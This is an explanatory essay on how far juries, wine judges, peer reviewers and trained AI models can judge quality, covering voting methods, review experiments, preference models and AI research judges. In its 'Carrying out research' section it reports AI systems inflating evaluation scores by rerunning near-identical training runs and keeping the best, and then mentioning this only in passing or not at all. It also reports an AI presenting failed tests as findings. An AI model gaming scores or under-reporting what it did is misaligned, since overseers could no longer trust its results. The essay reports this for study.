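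The art study comes closest to the work of a jury. Twenty art professionals, most of them gallery managers, and twenty graduate students with no training in art judged from reproductions whether each of 90 twentieth-century works would sell for more than $30,000. They also predicted how others would answer. Most works sell for less, so anyone unsure about a picture sensibly guesses low. But when everyone guesses low for the same reason, a vote counts that reason again with each voter. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, and a majority of the professionals had only a 10 per cent chance. Under the new method, about a quarter of the votes was enough to judge a work expensive. The method removed the bias and made the panel about as good as its best members at telling cheap works from expensive ones.

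The method's proofs assume a very large panel of ideal reasoners, and the method can do no better than the panel's combined evidence. If nobody on the panel had heard of Harrisburg, asking about other people's answers would not have revealed it. Someone who wants an option to win can also cheat by predicting that few people will choose it, though rewarding honest answers may discourage this.

Suppose three members of the prize jury vote for the ferry story and expect 90 per cent of jurors to agree, while two vote for the wedding story but expect 70 per cent to prefer the ferry story. On average, the jurors predict that the ferry story will get 82 per cent of the votes, but it gets only 60 per cent, so the wedding story is surprisingly popular. If one story is better, the two dissenters may have noticed that the groom's brother is absent and guessed that most readers wouldn't. Five jurors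 are too few to settle which story is better, but the result would be a good reason to ask the dissenters what they saw.

### When no fact lies beyond the verdicts

Prelec and colleagues could score their art panels because the works had market prices. They also asked each person for a thumbs up or thumbs down on every work, but didn't use those answers in the paper. A price can show that someone guessed the price wrong, but not that they were wrong to like the picture.

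If only people's responses make one story better than another, the dissenters' votes need a different interpretation. Suppose 40 per cent of diners like aniseed, but diners on average expect only 25 per cent to like it. Aniseed is then surprisingly popular, which shows only that diners underestimated how many others like it. The two jurors who prefer the wedding story may likewise have an unusual taste and know it.

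The meaning of the jury theorem also depends on what makes a verdict right. A juror can be right 60 per cent of the time only if there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a standard constructed by a society would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote. For instance, one could define the better story as the one that most people with the jurors' training would prefer. The jury would then be a small sample of those people, and a larger jury would estimate their opinion more accurately, including their prejudices. If each juror instead votes for the story she thinks she would most enjoy rereading, the majority tends to pick the story that suits most of the jurors.

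Cultural consensus theory was designed to find a standard of this kind. A later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, describes the method's results as "culturally appropriate or correct answers", but the Guatemalan survey shows that an answer can be culturally appropriate without being correct. Seventeen of the 24 informants said that polio was not contagious. With informants as consistent as these, the method would almost certainly return that as the answer. This would accurately describe what the townspeople believed, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to act on it. A doctor can point to the virus to show that the answer is wrong. But if the ferry story can be judged only by the jurors' shared standard, then "appropriate" and "correct" mean the same thing, and an outsider who disagrees is applying a different standard instead of making a mistake.

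Repeated averaging may make more sense in such cases. Lehrer (2007), in *Consensus in art and science*, proposes using the final weights to measure expertise on matters other than probabilities. That seems too generous, since the first juror gained influence over the ferry story just by listening less. Martini and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the weights can express concern for other people instead of respect for their knowledge. Friends choosing a restaurant want to eat together, so they have a reason to keep adjusting until they agree. If one of them barely changes her position, the others may learn that she cares more about the choice, perhaps because she is a vegetarian, but she may just be inconsiderate.

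Jurors who average their scores in this spirit may all be satisfied with the winner without relying on any fact about the stories. But the calculation gives the entrants no weight, and a losing writer has no reason to take the jurors' satisfaction as evidence that her story was worse.

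## How far experts agree, and why

Real juries may be much better or worse than the invented ones in those calculations. Researchers have tested judges of wine, research papers, pictures and songs, and many of the results reflect badly on the judges. But critics of expert judgement often confuse three failures that need different remedies.

Suppose one juror gives the ferry story an 8 and another gives it a 5. Both may be erratic, and would swap scores next month. Or both may be steady, and one loves spare prose more than the other does. If both give it an 8, one may have copied the other. We can't tell which of these happened from a single score per juror.

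| Failure | How to detect it | What averaging more judges does |
|---|---|---|
| A judge contradicts earlier verdicts | Give the judge the same work again in disguise | Cancels random errors |
| Judges differ from one another | Compare the gaps between judges with each judge's own inconsistency | Describes the group's average taste |
| Judges agree because they copied | Compare groups that can't see each other's verdicts | Leaves the copied error in place |

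### The same wine three times

At the California State Fair wine competition, panels of four expert judges taste wines blind and award medals. From 2005 to 2008, the winemaker Robert Hodgson had each panel served 30 glasses at a time, three of them from the same bottle. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports results for 65 to 70 judges a year. Only about one in ten judges kept the three identical glasses within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold.

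Differences in taste can't explain this, because each judge's own scores were inconsistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a formal test of this consistency, which a judge passes by giving similar scores to identical wines. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed were highly experienced professionals.

Hume expected practice to make a judge's feelings clearer, but these results show that long practice doesn't even guarantee consistency. Hume also wanted a judge to be calm and to return to a work more than once, and tasting thirty wines in a row hardly allows for either. Many of the wines may also have been close in quality, and Hume accepted that rankings are uncertain in such cases. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which fits this explanation.

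Consistency doesn't prove skill either, since a judge who always preferred the sweetest wine could pass the test. The prize office could still check how consistent its jurors are by changing the title and names in an old entry and resubmitting it without telling them, although they would probably recognise a story more easily than a wine.

### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Volunteer reviewers score the submitted papers, and area chairs recommend which to accept. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious of these conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021. The table combines results from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in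 *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

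The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count 118 withdrawn papers as cases of agreement. The committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the remaining papers.

No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the experiments can't separate erratic reviewers from steady ones with different tastes. The 2021 organisers asked chairs to look at the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split. In 48 per cent of responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right.

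Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. Anyone can check the proof afterwards, much as anyone could check for the key in Hume's barrel. When two committees agree about what a paper proves but differ over how much it matters, they have nothing similar to check.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, also divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

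score = quality that reviewers perceive in common + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but it could include a tired reviewer's carelessness as well as a settled view of what matters in research.

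If those figures fully described how scores vary, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at about 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or .75, but they correlated at .55. Reviewers on the same committee therefore seem to have judged more alike than reviewers on different committees. Committee members may have influenced each other in discussion, or the chairs may have chosen like-minded people.

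### Better at rejecting than at choosing

The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One recommended 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Disagreement about these recommendations was 8 per cent lower than chance would produce, compared with 35 per cent lower for ordinary acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (.22), and one of those papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

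Some of this is statistically expected, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Citations are also a form of popularity. But the wine judges, too, were more consistent about what they disliked. This is awkward for Hume, whose standard depends most on judges who can recognise the finest works. A jury could probably defend rejecting the weakest three hundred stories much more confidently than choosing the winner.

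More consistent committees are not necessarily better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting their references would always agree. They add that if mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper loses every time. For the same reason, a writer undervalued by one prize jury would want other prizes to use different jurors.

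### Why agreement can fall when no judge has changed

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that, in ordinary reviews from 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, including that reviewers judge independently, they would agree that often if each were right about 73 per cent of the time. But a shared fashion could produce the same level of agreement whether or not the reviewers were right.

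In *The Review Lottery* (2026), Feilian Huang used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed 20 to 25 per cent of the time between 2017 and 2025, with no reliable trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9 per cent, while the true figure was 26.6 per cent.

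Agreement between reviewers' first impressions has changed more. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, examined the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. The number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027, and the estimated correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper fell from .27 to .19. In simulations based on these scores, the conference rejected one in eight of the top tenth of papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027. "Top" here means what many independent reviewers would have rated highly, so the simulations can't detect mistakes that reviewers share.

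Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, reviewers disagreed slightly less, as the variance among scores for a single paper fell from 2.27 to 2.05. But the papers became harder to tell apart. The estimated variance between them fell by a third, so ordinary differences of opinion mattered more. In 2027, most of the further loss of reliability came from a coarser scale and fewer reviews per paper.

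A prize jury could see the same effect. If the weakest writers stopped entering, the jurors' scores would correlate less with one another, even if every juror judged as before. The office would be wrong to blame the jurors but would have good reason to ask for more readings of each story.

### Steady people with different tastes

To measure private taste, researchers have to separate it from inconsistency. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp did this by asking people to rate the same faces twice. If nearly everyone rates some faces higher than others, that is shared taste. If one person rates a face higher than other people do in both sessions, that is private taste. Changes in a person's ratings between sessions count as inconsistency.

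Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Half of them rated by their own taste. For paintings, private taste produced a variance of 1.342 and shared taste 0.460, so private taste made up 74 per cent of the combined variance. For faces, it made up only 36 per cent. Counting some women's generally higher ratings as private taste too raises these figures to 79 and 44 per cent.

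Erratic ratings can't explain the disagreement about paintings. Unlike most of Hodgson's wine judges, these women were mostly consistent from one session to the next. On average, a woman's ratings in the two sessions correlated at about .71, while the ratings of two different women correlated at only about .20.

How much private taste affects a judgement depends on what people are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judging whether unfamiliar faces were male or female agreed with each other (.79) almost as well as with themselves (.87). When they judged how dominant a face looked, they agreed less with each other (.37) and with themselves (.62). Leder and colleagues cite earlier work by Edward Vessel, who found more agreement about landscapes and faces than about artworks and architecture. One suggested explanation is that people have more practical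 reasons to respond alike to natural things. But *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, although the researchers had expected less agreement about opera because it is the more artificial style.

A group's average can be very stable even if its members disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's ratings of the beauty of images correlated at only .40 on average. Yet when the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at .976. A publisher could use such an average to choose a cover that suits most buyers, though it might still be a poor guide to what a particular buyer will like.

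Hume can accept most of this, since he allowed for innocent differences of temperament, though perhaps not for differences this large. The women in the painting study were mostly psychology students who answered about a third of the questions on an art quiz correctly, and they saw each painting for five seconds before rating it. So the study doesn't test his claim about qualified judges. Training might bring such people's tastes closer together or make them more individual.

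### Agreement without new information

After ICLR reviewers read the authors' replies and one another's comments, their scores move closer together. For papers that authors didn't withdraw in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from .15 to .33. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in scores without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, from .15 to .26, but the proportion of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent.

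Real discussions may do better, because an author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two separate committees' average scores barely rose, from .575 before discussion to .586 afterwards. It should have risen more if discussion mostly revealed merits that any careful reader could see.

Reviewers who consult the same AI model might also come to agree without talking to one another. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a third machine-learning conference, which randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the looser policy, and average scores were almost identical. However, 22.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers under the ban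 admitted using a model anyway, and averages can stay the same even if reviewers start making the same mistakes.

### Eight separate audiences

The Music Lab experiment tested copying more directly. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads.

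Hits were bigger in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone, and different worlds produced different hits. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Anyone who looked at just one world would have seen a strong consensus, but could not have told how much of it came from a few early downloads without comparing that world with the others.

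A song's quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among people who chose alone, still affected its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that failures looked like hits. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs.

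This supports a weak version of Hume's claim. If popularity among independent listeners is a fair measure of merit, then merit can limit the effect of fashion, but much still depends on luck. The experiment can't show what would happen over centuries, or whether the teenagers' favourites were good. It does suggest a stricter test of time than Hume's, which is whether people who had never heard of Homer's reputation also singled him out.

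### Seeing a picture again

People can also come to agree without copying anyone's opinion, because they have all seen the same pictures. James Cutting's students, for instance, grew to like the paintings that he showed them more often.

But Gizmodo points out that Cutting used works by acclaimed artists. Repeated viewing might have given his students time to notice real merits. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) therefore included an artist whom critics despise, Thomas Kinkade, along with the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure and Millais's more.

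Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hume's prediction that showy beauties lose their appeal when one returns to them. However, the two painters differ in many ways besides quality, and people may tire of Kinkade's style for some other reason. The experiment also relied on the critics' judgement that Kinkade is bad, so it doesn't show a sceptic why that judgement should count.

An episode that Meskin and colleagues report from their own work shows how easily such an experiment can become circular. For a follow-up, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but they dropped the paintings after starting to like them, reasoning that bad pictures should have become less appealing. If researchers remove every picture that becomes more appealing with repeated viewing, the remaining pictures are bound to support their theory. This doesn't undermine the Kinkade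 result, which came earlier, but a follow-up would need to fix its list of bad pictures in advance.

### Believing that a person made it

Beliefs about who made a work can affect how people judge it, or the judgement can affect the belief. In late 2024, a blogger showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made and which was their favourite. The median reader got 60 per cent right. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had judged whether their own favourite was human-made. After the researchers allowed for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to readers overall, a person was still 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

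The effect was almost the same for AI-made favourites as for human ones. Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and 80 per cent of those readers believed a human had made it.

The readers may have liked pictures more because they believed a person had made them, or they may have assumed that anything they liked so much must have come from a person. Chen and colleagues can't tell which from these answers. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, a guess of "human" was 11.5 percentage points more likely. Because the ratings came first, this result fits the second explanation better, but the consent form said the study was about authorship, so readers may already have been guessing as they read.

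In other experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, people rated a picture lower when researchers told them a machine had made it. In one case they did so even though they had already rated the same picture without knowing. Hume might call that prejudice, since the picture hadn't changed. Someone who thinks the maker's effort and intentions are part of a work's merit would say the new rating corrected a mistake. None of these results shows whether the effect would fade after ten years of living with the picture.

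Such a belief could also mislead jurors who never spoke to each other. Five jurors might each rank the ferry story first, partly because its author seemed to have lost a brother. If they then learned that a language model wrote it, all five might change their minds, and the prize office would have to choose between two unanimous verdicts.

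## Machines trained on recorded verdicts

If a language model can write a story that a whole jury ranks first, the prize office may wonder whether one could also judge. To build such a judge, engineers usually show people two items at a time, record which one each person picks, and train a "preference model" to predict those picks. Developers also use preference models to train chatbots, by rewarding the replies that the preference model predicts people would choose.

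### From choices to scores

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each item has a score, and the scores of two items determine how often people will choose one over the other:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. The chance depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent.

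Training starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them after each recorded choice. Let p be the model's current estimate of the chance that a reader prefers the ferry story to the wedding story. When a reader picks the ferry story, its lead in score over the wedding story grows by a small step multiplied by 1 − p. When a reader picks the wedding story, that lead shrinks by the same step multiplied by p. A choice the model predicted with confidence therefore changes the scores little. In practice a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score stories nobody has compared.

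Suppose 60 of 100 readers pick the ferry story. The increases and decreases cancel when 60 × (1 − p) = 40 × p, so p is 0.6. The gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4, or about 0.4.

Two very different groups of 100 readers could produce the same gap of 0.4. In one, every reader mildly prefers the ferry story and chooses it six times in ten. In the other, 60 readers love spare prose and always choose the ferry story, while 40 love ornate prose and always choose the wedding story. Nobody in the second group holds the mild preference that the model has learned. Asking 100,000 readers instead of 100 would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. A story-writing system trained to earn the highest score would write spare stories every time, and readers who love ornate prose would get nothing they liked.

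Engineers can avoid this by recording who made each choice and fitting separate scores for different people. The study of paintings and faces described earlier similarly separated private from shared taste by asking the same people twice.

A single list of scores also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose two-thirds of readers prefer the ferry story to the wedding story, two-thirds prefer the wedding story to one about a lighthouse, and two-thirds prefer the lighthouse story to the ferry story. This can happen if three equal groups rank the stories differently. The formula fits best when all three scores are equal, so it predicts an even split for every pair and is wrong about all three.

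### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge research papers. They use "scientific taste" to mean the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They cite Hume for the view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and treat a paper's citation count as the community's verdict on it.

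The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv that were published by the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations whatever their merit. One paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the higher count. About 83 per cent of the pairs came from physics.

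The judge is a language model that reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. It doesn't use Bradley and Terry's formula. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair, and an attempt scores 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that pair. The score depends only on the answer, so an attempt with poor reasoning and the right answer still scores 1.

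For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data and had wider gaps in citations. Language models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the team gave each model every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Under this rule, random guessing would score about 25 per cent and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

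A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 69.7 per cent before this training and 82.7 per cent after it. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that has since been superseded, scored 81.6 per cent without it. The difference between the two models' final scores is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck, but bringing a fairly small model level with a leading one is still impressive.

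The table shows how the same 30-billion-parameter model did on other tests.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
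| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model's improvement on the 2025 papers can't have come only from memorized citation counts. Some of these papers came out after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, and training improved accuracy on those by about 12 percentage points too.

The results for other fields are more mixed. Training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, but training on every field raised it to 81.2. So some of what the model learned applies across fields, and some is probably specific to physics, though the full training set was also nearly ten times as large.

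The peer-review result seems like the best evidence that the model learned more than citation habits, but it covers only pairs of papers with very different scores. Tong and colleagues took these pairs from the highest-rated and lowest-rated tenths of submissions to the ICLR conference, after removing papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. At NeurIPS, reviewers' scores were much better at picking out poor papers than at ranking the accepted ones, so a test that leaves out the middle can't show whether the model could do the harder part of a reviewer's job.

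Tong and colleagues also tried to rule out some simple explanations. Well-known authors may attract citations whatever they write, so one test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter. Another used 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the test and the size of the model, so the model probably does not rely mostly on recognising prominent authors or popular subjects. It could still be responding to how well researchers promote their results in the abstract, which would attract citations within any topic.

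### What a citation is evidence of

Whether the model has learned a standard of good research depends on what a citation means. A researcher who cites a paper tells her readers that it is relevant, which is hardly testimony that it is good, since she may be using its method, acknowledging a rival or correcting a mistake. Nor is a citation the kind of consent that could give a standard authority, because nobody who cites a paper agrees to accept citation counts as the measure of research.

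Citations come closest to agreement that can serve as evidence. If hundreds of groups keep using a method, it probably works, since most of them would have dropped a method that failed. But researchers often find papers in other papers' reference lists, so an early lead in citations can grow, much as early leads in downloads did in the Music Lab experiment. A citation can still be evidence of a paper's quality, but the researcher who made it often didn't intend it as a judgement.

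Hume accepted a joint verdict only from judges with practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice, but citation counts include citations by any researcher who publishes, including the paper's author and the author's friends. Tong and colleagues also appeal to Kant, but he meant other people's possible judgements, not their actual ones.

The model is asked which paper has more citations, not which is better. In one published example, it correctly favours a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data. One of its reasons, that optimisation methods stay useful for longer, is one a good researcher might also give. Another, "citation momentum", is about popularity. The training rewards both kinds of reason equally if they lead to the more cited paper.

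The test on online attention raises the same doubt. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that the model's judgement generalises, and they note that the score measures attention and not scientific quality. Becoming better at predicting what people share online makes sense if the model learned what gets noticed, but has no obvious explanation if it learned what makes research sound.

The model is also given too little of a paper to judge whether it is sound. If one team ran an experiment and another invented the same results, their abstracts could be identical, and the model would have to treat the papers alike. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it mainly on titles and abstracts, that citations are an imperfect signal, and that some important papers get few citations at first. They define impact as all the citations a paper will ever receive, but they counted citations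 to the 2025 papers in July 2026.

### Ideas that other models preferred

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. For each of 4,000 recent papers, this model wrote eight follow-up ideas, each a title and an abstract. The judge compared every pair of the eight, and an idea's reward was the share of the other seven it beat.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Instead, three other leading language models chose which of two abstracts would get more citations, and the majority vote decided each comparison. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time, and beat ideas from the three judging models 54.2 per cent of the time.

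The three models together had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time, so their judgements weren't arbitrary. But real authors didn't write their abstracts to score well with a language model, and this system's training rewarded it for doing so. Language models used as judges have biases, and a system trained to score well with one may benefit from biases the others share.

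Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had learned nothing from citations and scored only 58.1 per cent on the main test. The resulting ideas still beat those of the untrained version of the system 73.0 per cent of the time. The best system won 81.5 per cent of the time, so citation training accounts for only 8.5 of its 31.5 percentage points above an even split. The rest may reflect sensible preferences that the judge had without citation training, or a way of writing abstracts that language models like. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations, but experts who read the ideas blind, or groups who tried a random sample of them, could help to do so.

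### Carrying out research

An abstract can describe results that the research wouldn't produce. Two evaluations in 2026 tested whether AI systems can carry out a whole project and judge whether it succeeded.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first, in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and neither system had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once Epoch allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

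This task had a fixed scoring method, but both systems raised their scores without inventing anything, by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. If ten runs differ only by luck, the best will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical run. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still fell short of it.

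In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people judge a model's research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results on a six-point scale, as if reviewing for NeurIPS. One of the model's papers got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

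The system did all the engineering without help, and the authors found its initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. It went wrong later, when judging whether its evidence was good enough. It dropped its most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the failures as findings. In one project it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Tong and colleagues tested only the ability to propose a plausible idea, which was not the main difficulty here.

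A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the system's drafts. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. But it listed the fatal problems among minor ones, and the system mostly responded by adding qualifications, which didn't fix the papers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

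Two papers are a small sample, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) reduces the risk of that preference by grading the work against criteria that the original paper's author specifies. This makes the grading more consistent, but the criteria can miss a merit that the author didn't foresee, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to reward originality.

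When the company Prime Intellect gave models a fixed score to improve, they differed in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. These findings may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

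### Ninety-six per cent without looking

A test of taste can go wrong even when its judges are well qualified. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of TasteBench, in which models choose the better design in each of 250 pairs, including posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams. Three human experts judged every pair by craft, coherence and fit to the brief, and agreed unanimously on 247.

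Wu and colleagues audited the pairs and found that the better item usually came first. A rule that always chose the first item scored 95.6 per cent, and one that looked for telltale words in the file names scored 91.2 per cent. A model trained on these pairs could therefore have got an excellent score without learning anything about design.

Wu and colleagues shuffled the order of the items before testing five existing models, so that no model could gain by always choosing the first. All five scored 100 per cent on brands, books and technology, and between 84 and 91 per cent on the visual pairs. The team sensibly treats the perfect scores as a sign that those pairs were too easy, and counts those subjects as unmeasured instead of solved. The easy pairs resemble Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton, on which nearly everyone agrees, whereas a prize jury has to choose between stories much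 closer in quality.

Future tests can avoid these faults if their designers shuffle the items, remove revealing names and publish the scores of simple rules beside those of the models. A simple rule for predicting citations might count fashionable terms in the abstract. If it scored nearly as well as a trained model, the model's accuracy would be much less impressive.

### One person's taste

A model can avoid the problem of the two camps by learning from one person at a time. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked 30 people in their twenties to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. Each person also answered 35 questions from a language model about what they liked. The system used these answers and the person's ratings of 255 photographs to predict their ratings of the other 45.

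Its predictions were off by 0.55 points on average. Other participants, who saw the same 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, made less accurate predictions. Each person had five human predictors, and the system beat the best of them for 22 of the 30 people. On average, the human predictors were less accurate than the mean of everyone else's ratings. Their mistakes tended towards their own taste, the sort of prejudice Hume asked judges to set aside.

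The interviews helped only slightly. A neural network that used just the photographs and ratings had an average error of 0.56 and also beat the best human predictor for 22 people. The interviews seem to have helped most with the photographs people loved, where the full system reduced the error by about a fifth.

The system's predictions were also closer to people's original ratings than the ratings they gave two weeks or more later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can. This is less remarkable than it sounds if each rating combines a settled taste with a passing mood. The person's two ratings are then affected by two different moods, while a perfect prediction of settled taste would differ from the original rating only by the first mood. If the moods are independent and equally variable, a system could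 misjudge someone's settled taste by as much as a typical mood and still predict the original ratings as well as the second ratings do. Goldberg's models of psychologists had a similar advantage, because they left out the psychologists' inconsistency.

The system in this study is supposed to predict the person's own ratings, so the record and the standard can differ only a little. This works for choosing photographs to hang in someone's bedroom, but less well for a juror, who is trying to judge the stories and not just report what she likes.

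### Telling the standard from its proxy

A proxy usually, but not always, accompanies the quality one cares about. Citations are a proxy for good research, and the first position was a proxy for the experts' choice in TasteBench. High accuracy on new pairs from the same archive can't rule out that a model relies on a proxy, because the proxy usually works there too. In an invented example, two models judge 1,000 pairs of papers. The more fashionable paper is better in 800 pairs and worse in the other 200.

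| | Fashionable paper is better (800 pairs) | Fashionable paper is worse (200 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows fashion | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Model that judges merit, with some mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The overall scores are identical, and only the 200 pairs in which fashion and merit conflict can distinguish the models. To use those pairs, researchers need to know which paper is better by some means other than citations. In science, later replications sometimes show this. Researchers could record a model's verdicts on this year's papers and wait to see which results other laboratories reproduce. If the model often favoured little-cited papers whose results held up over popular ones whose results failed, it would have learned something that the citations in its training data didn't directly record.

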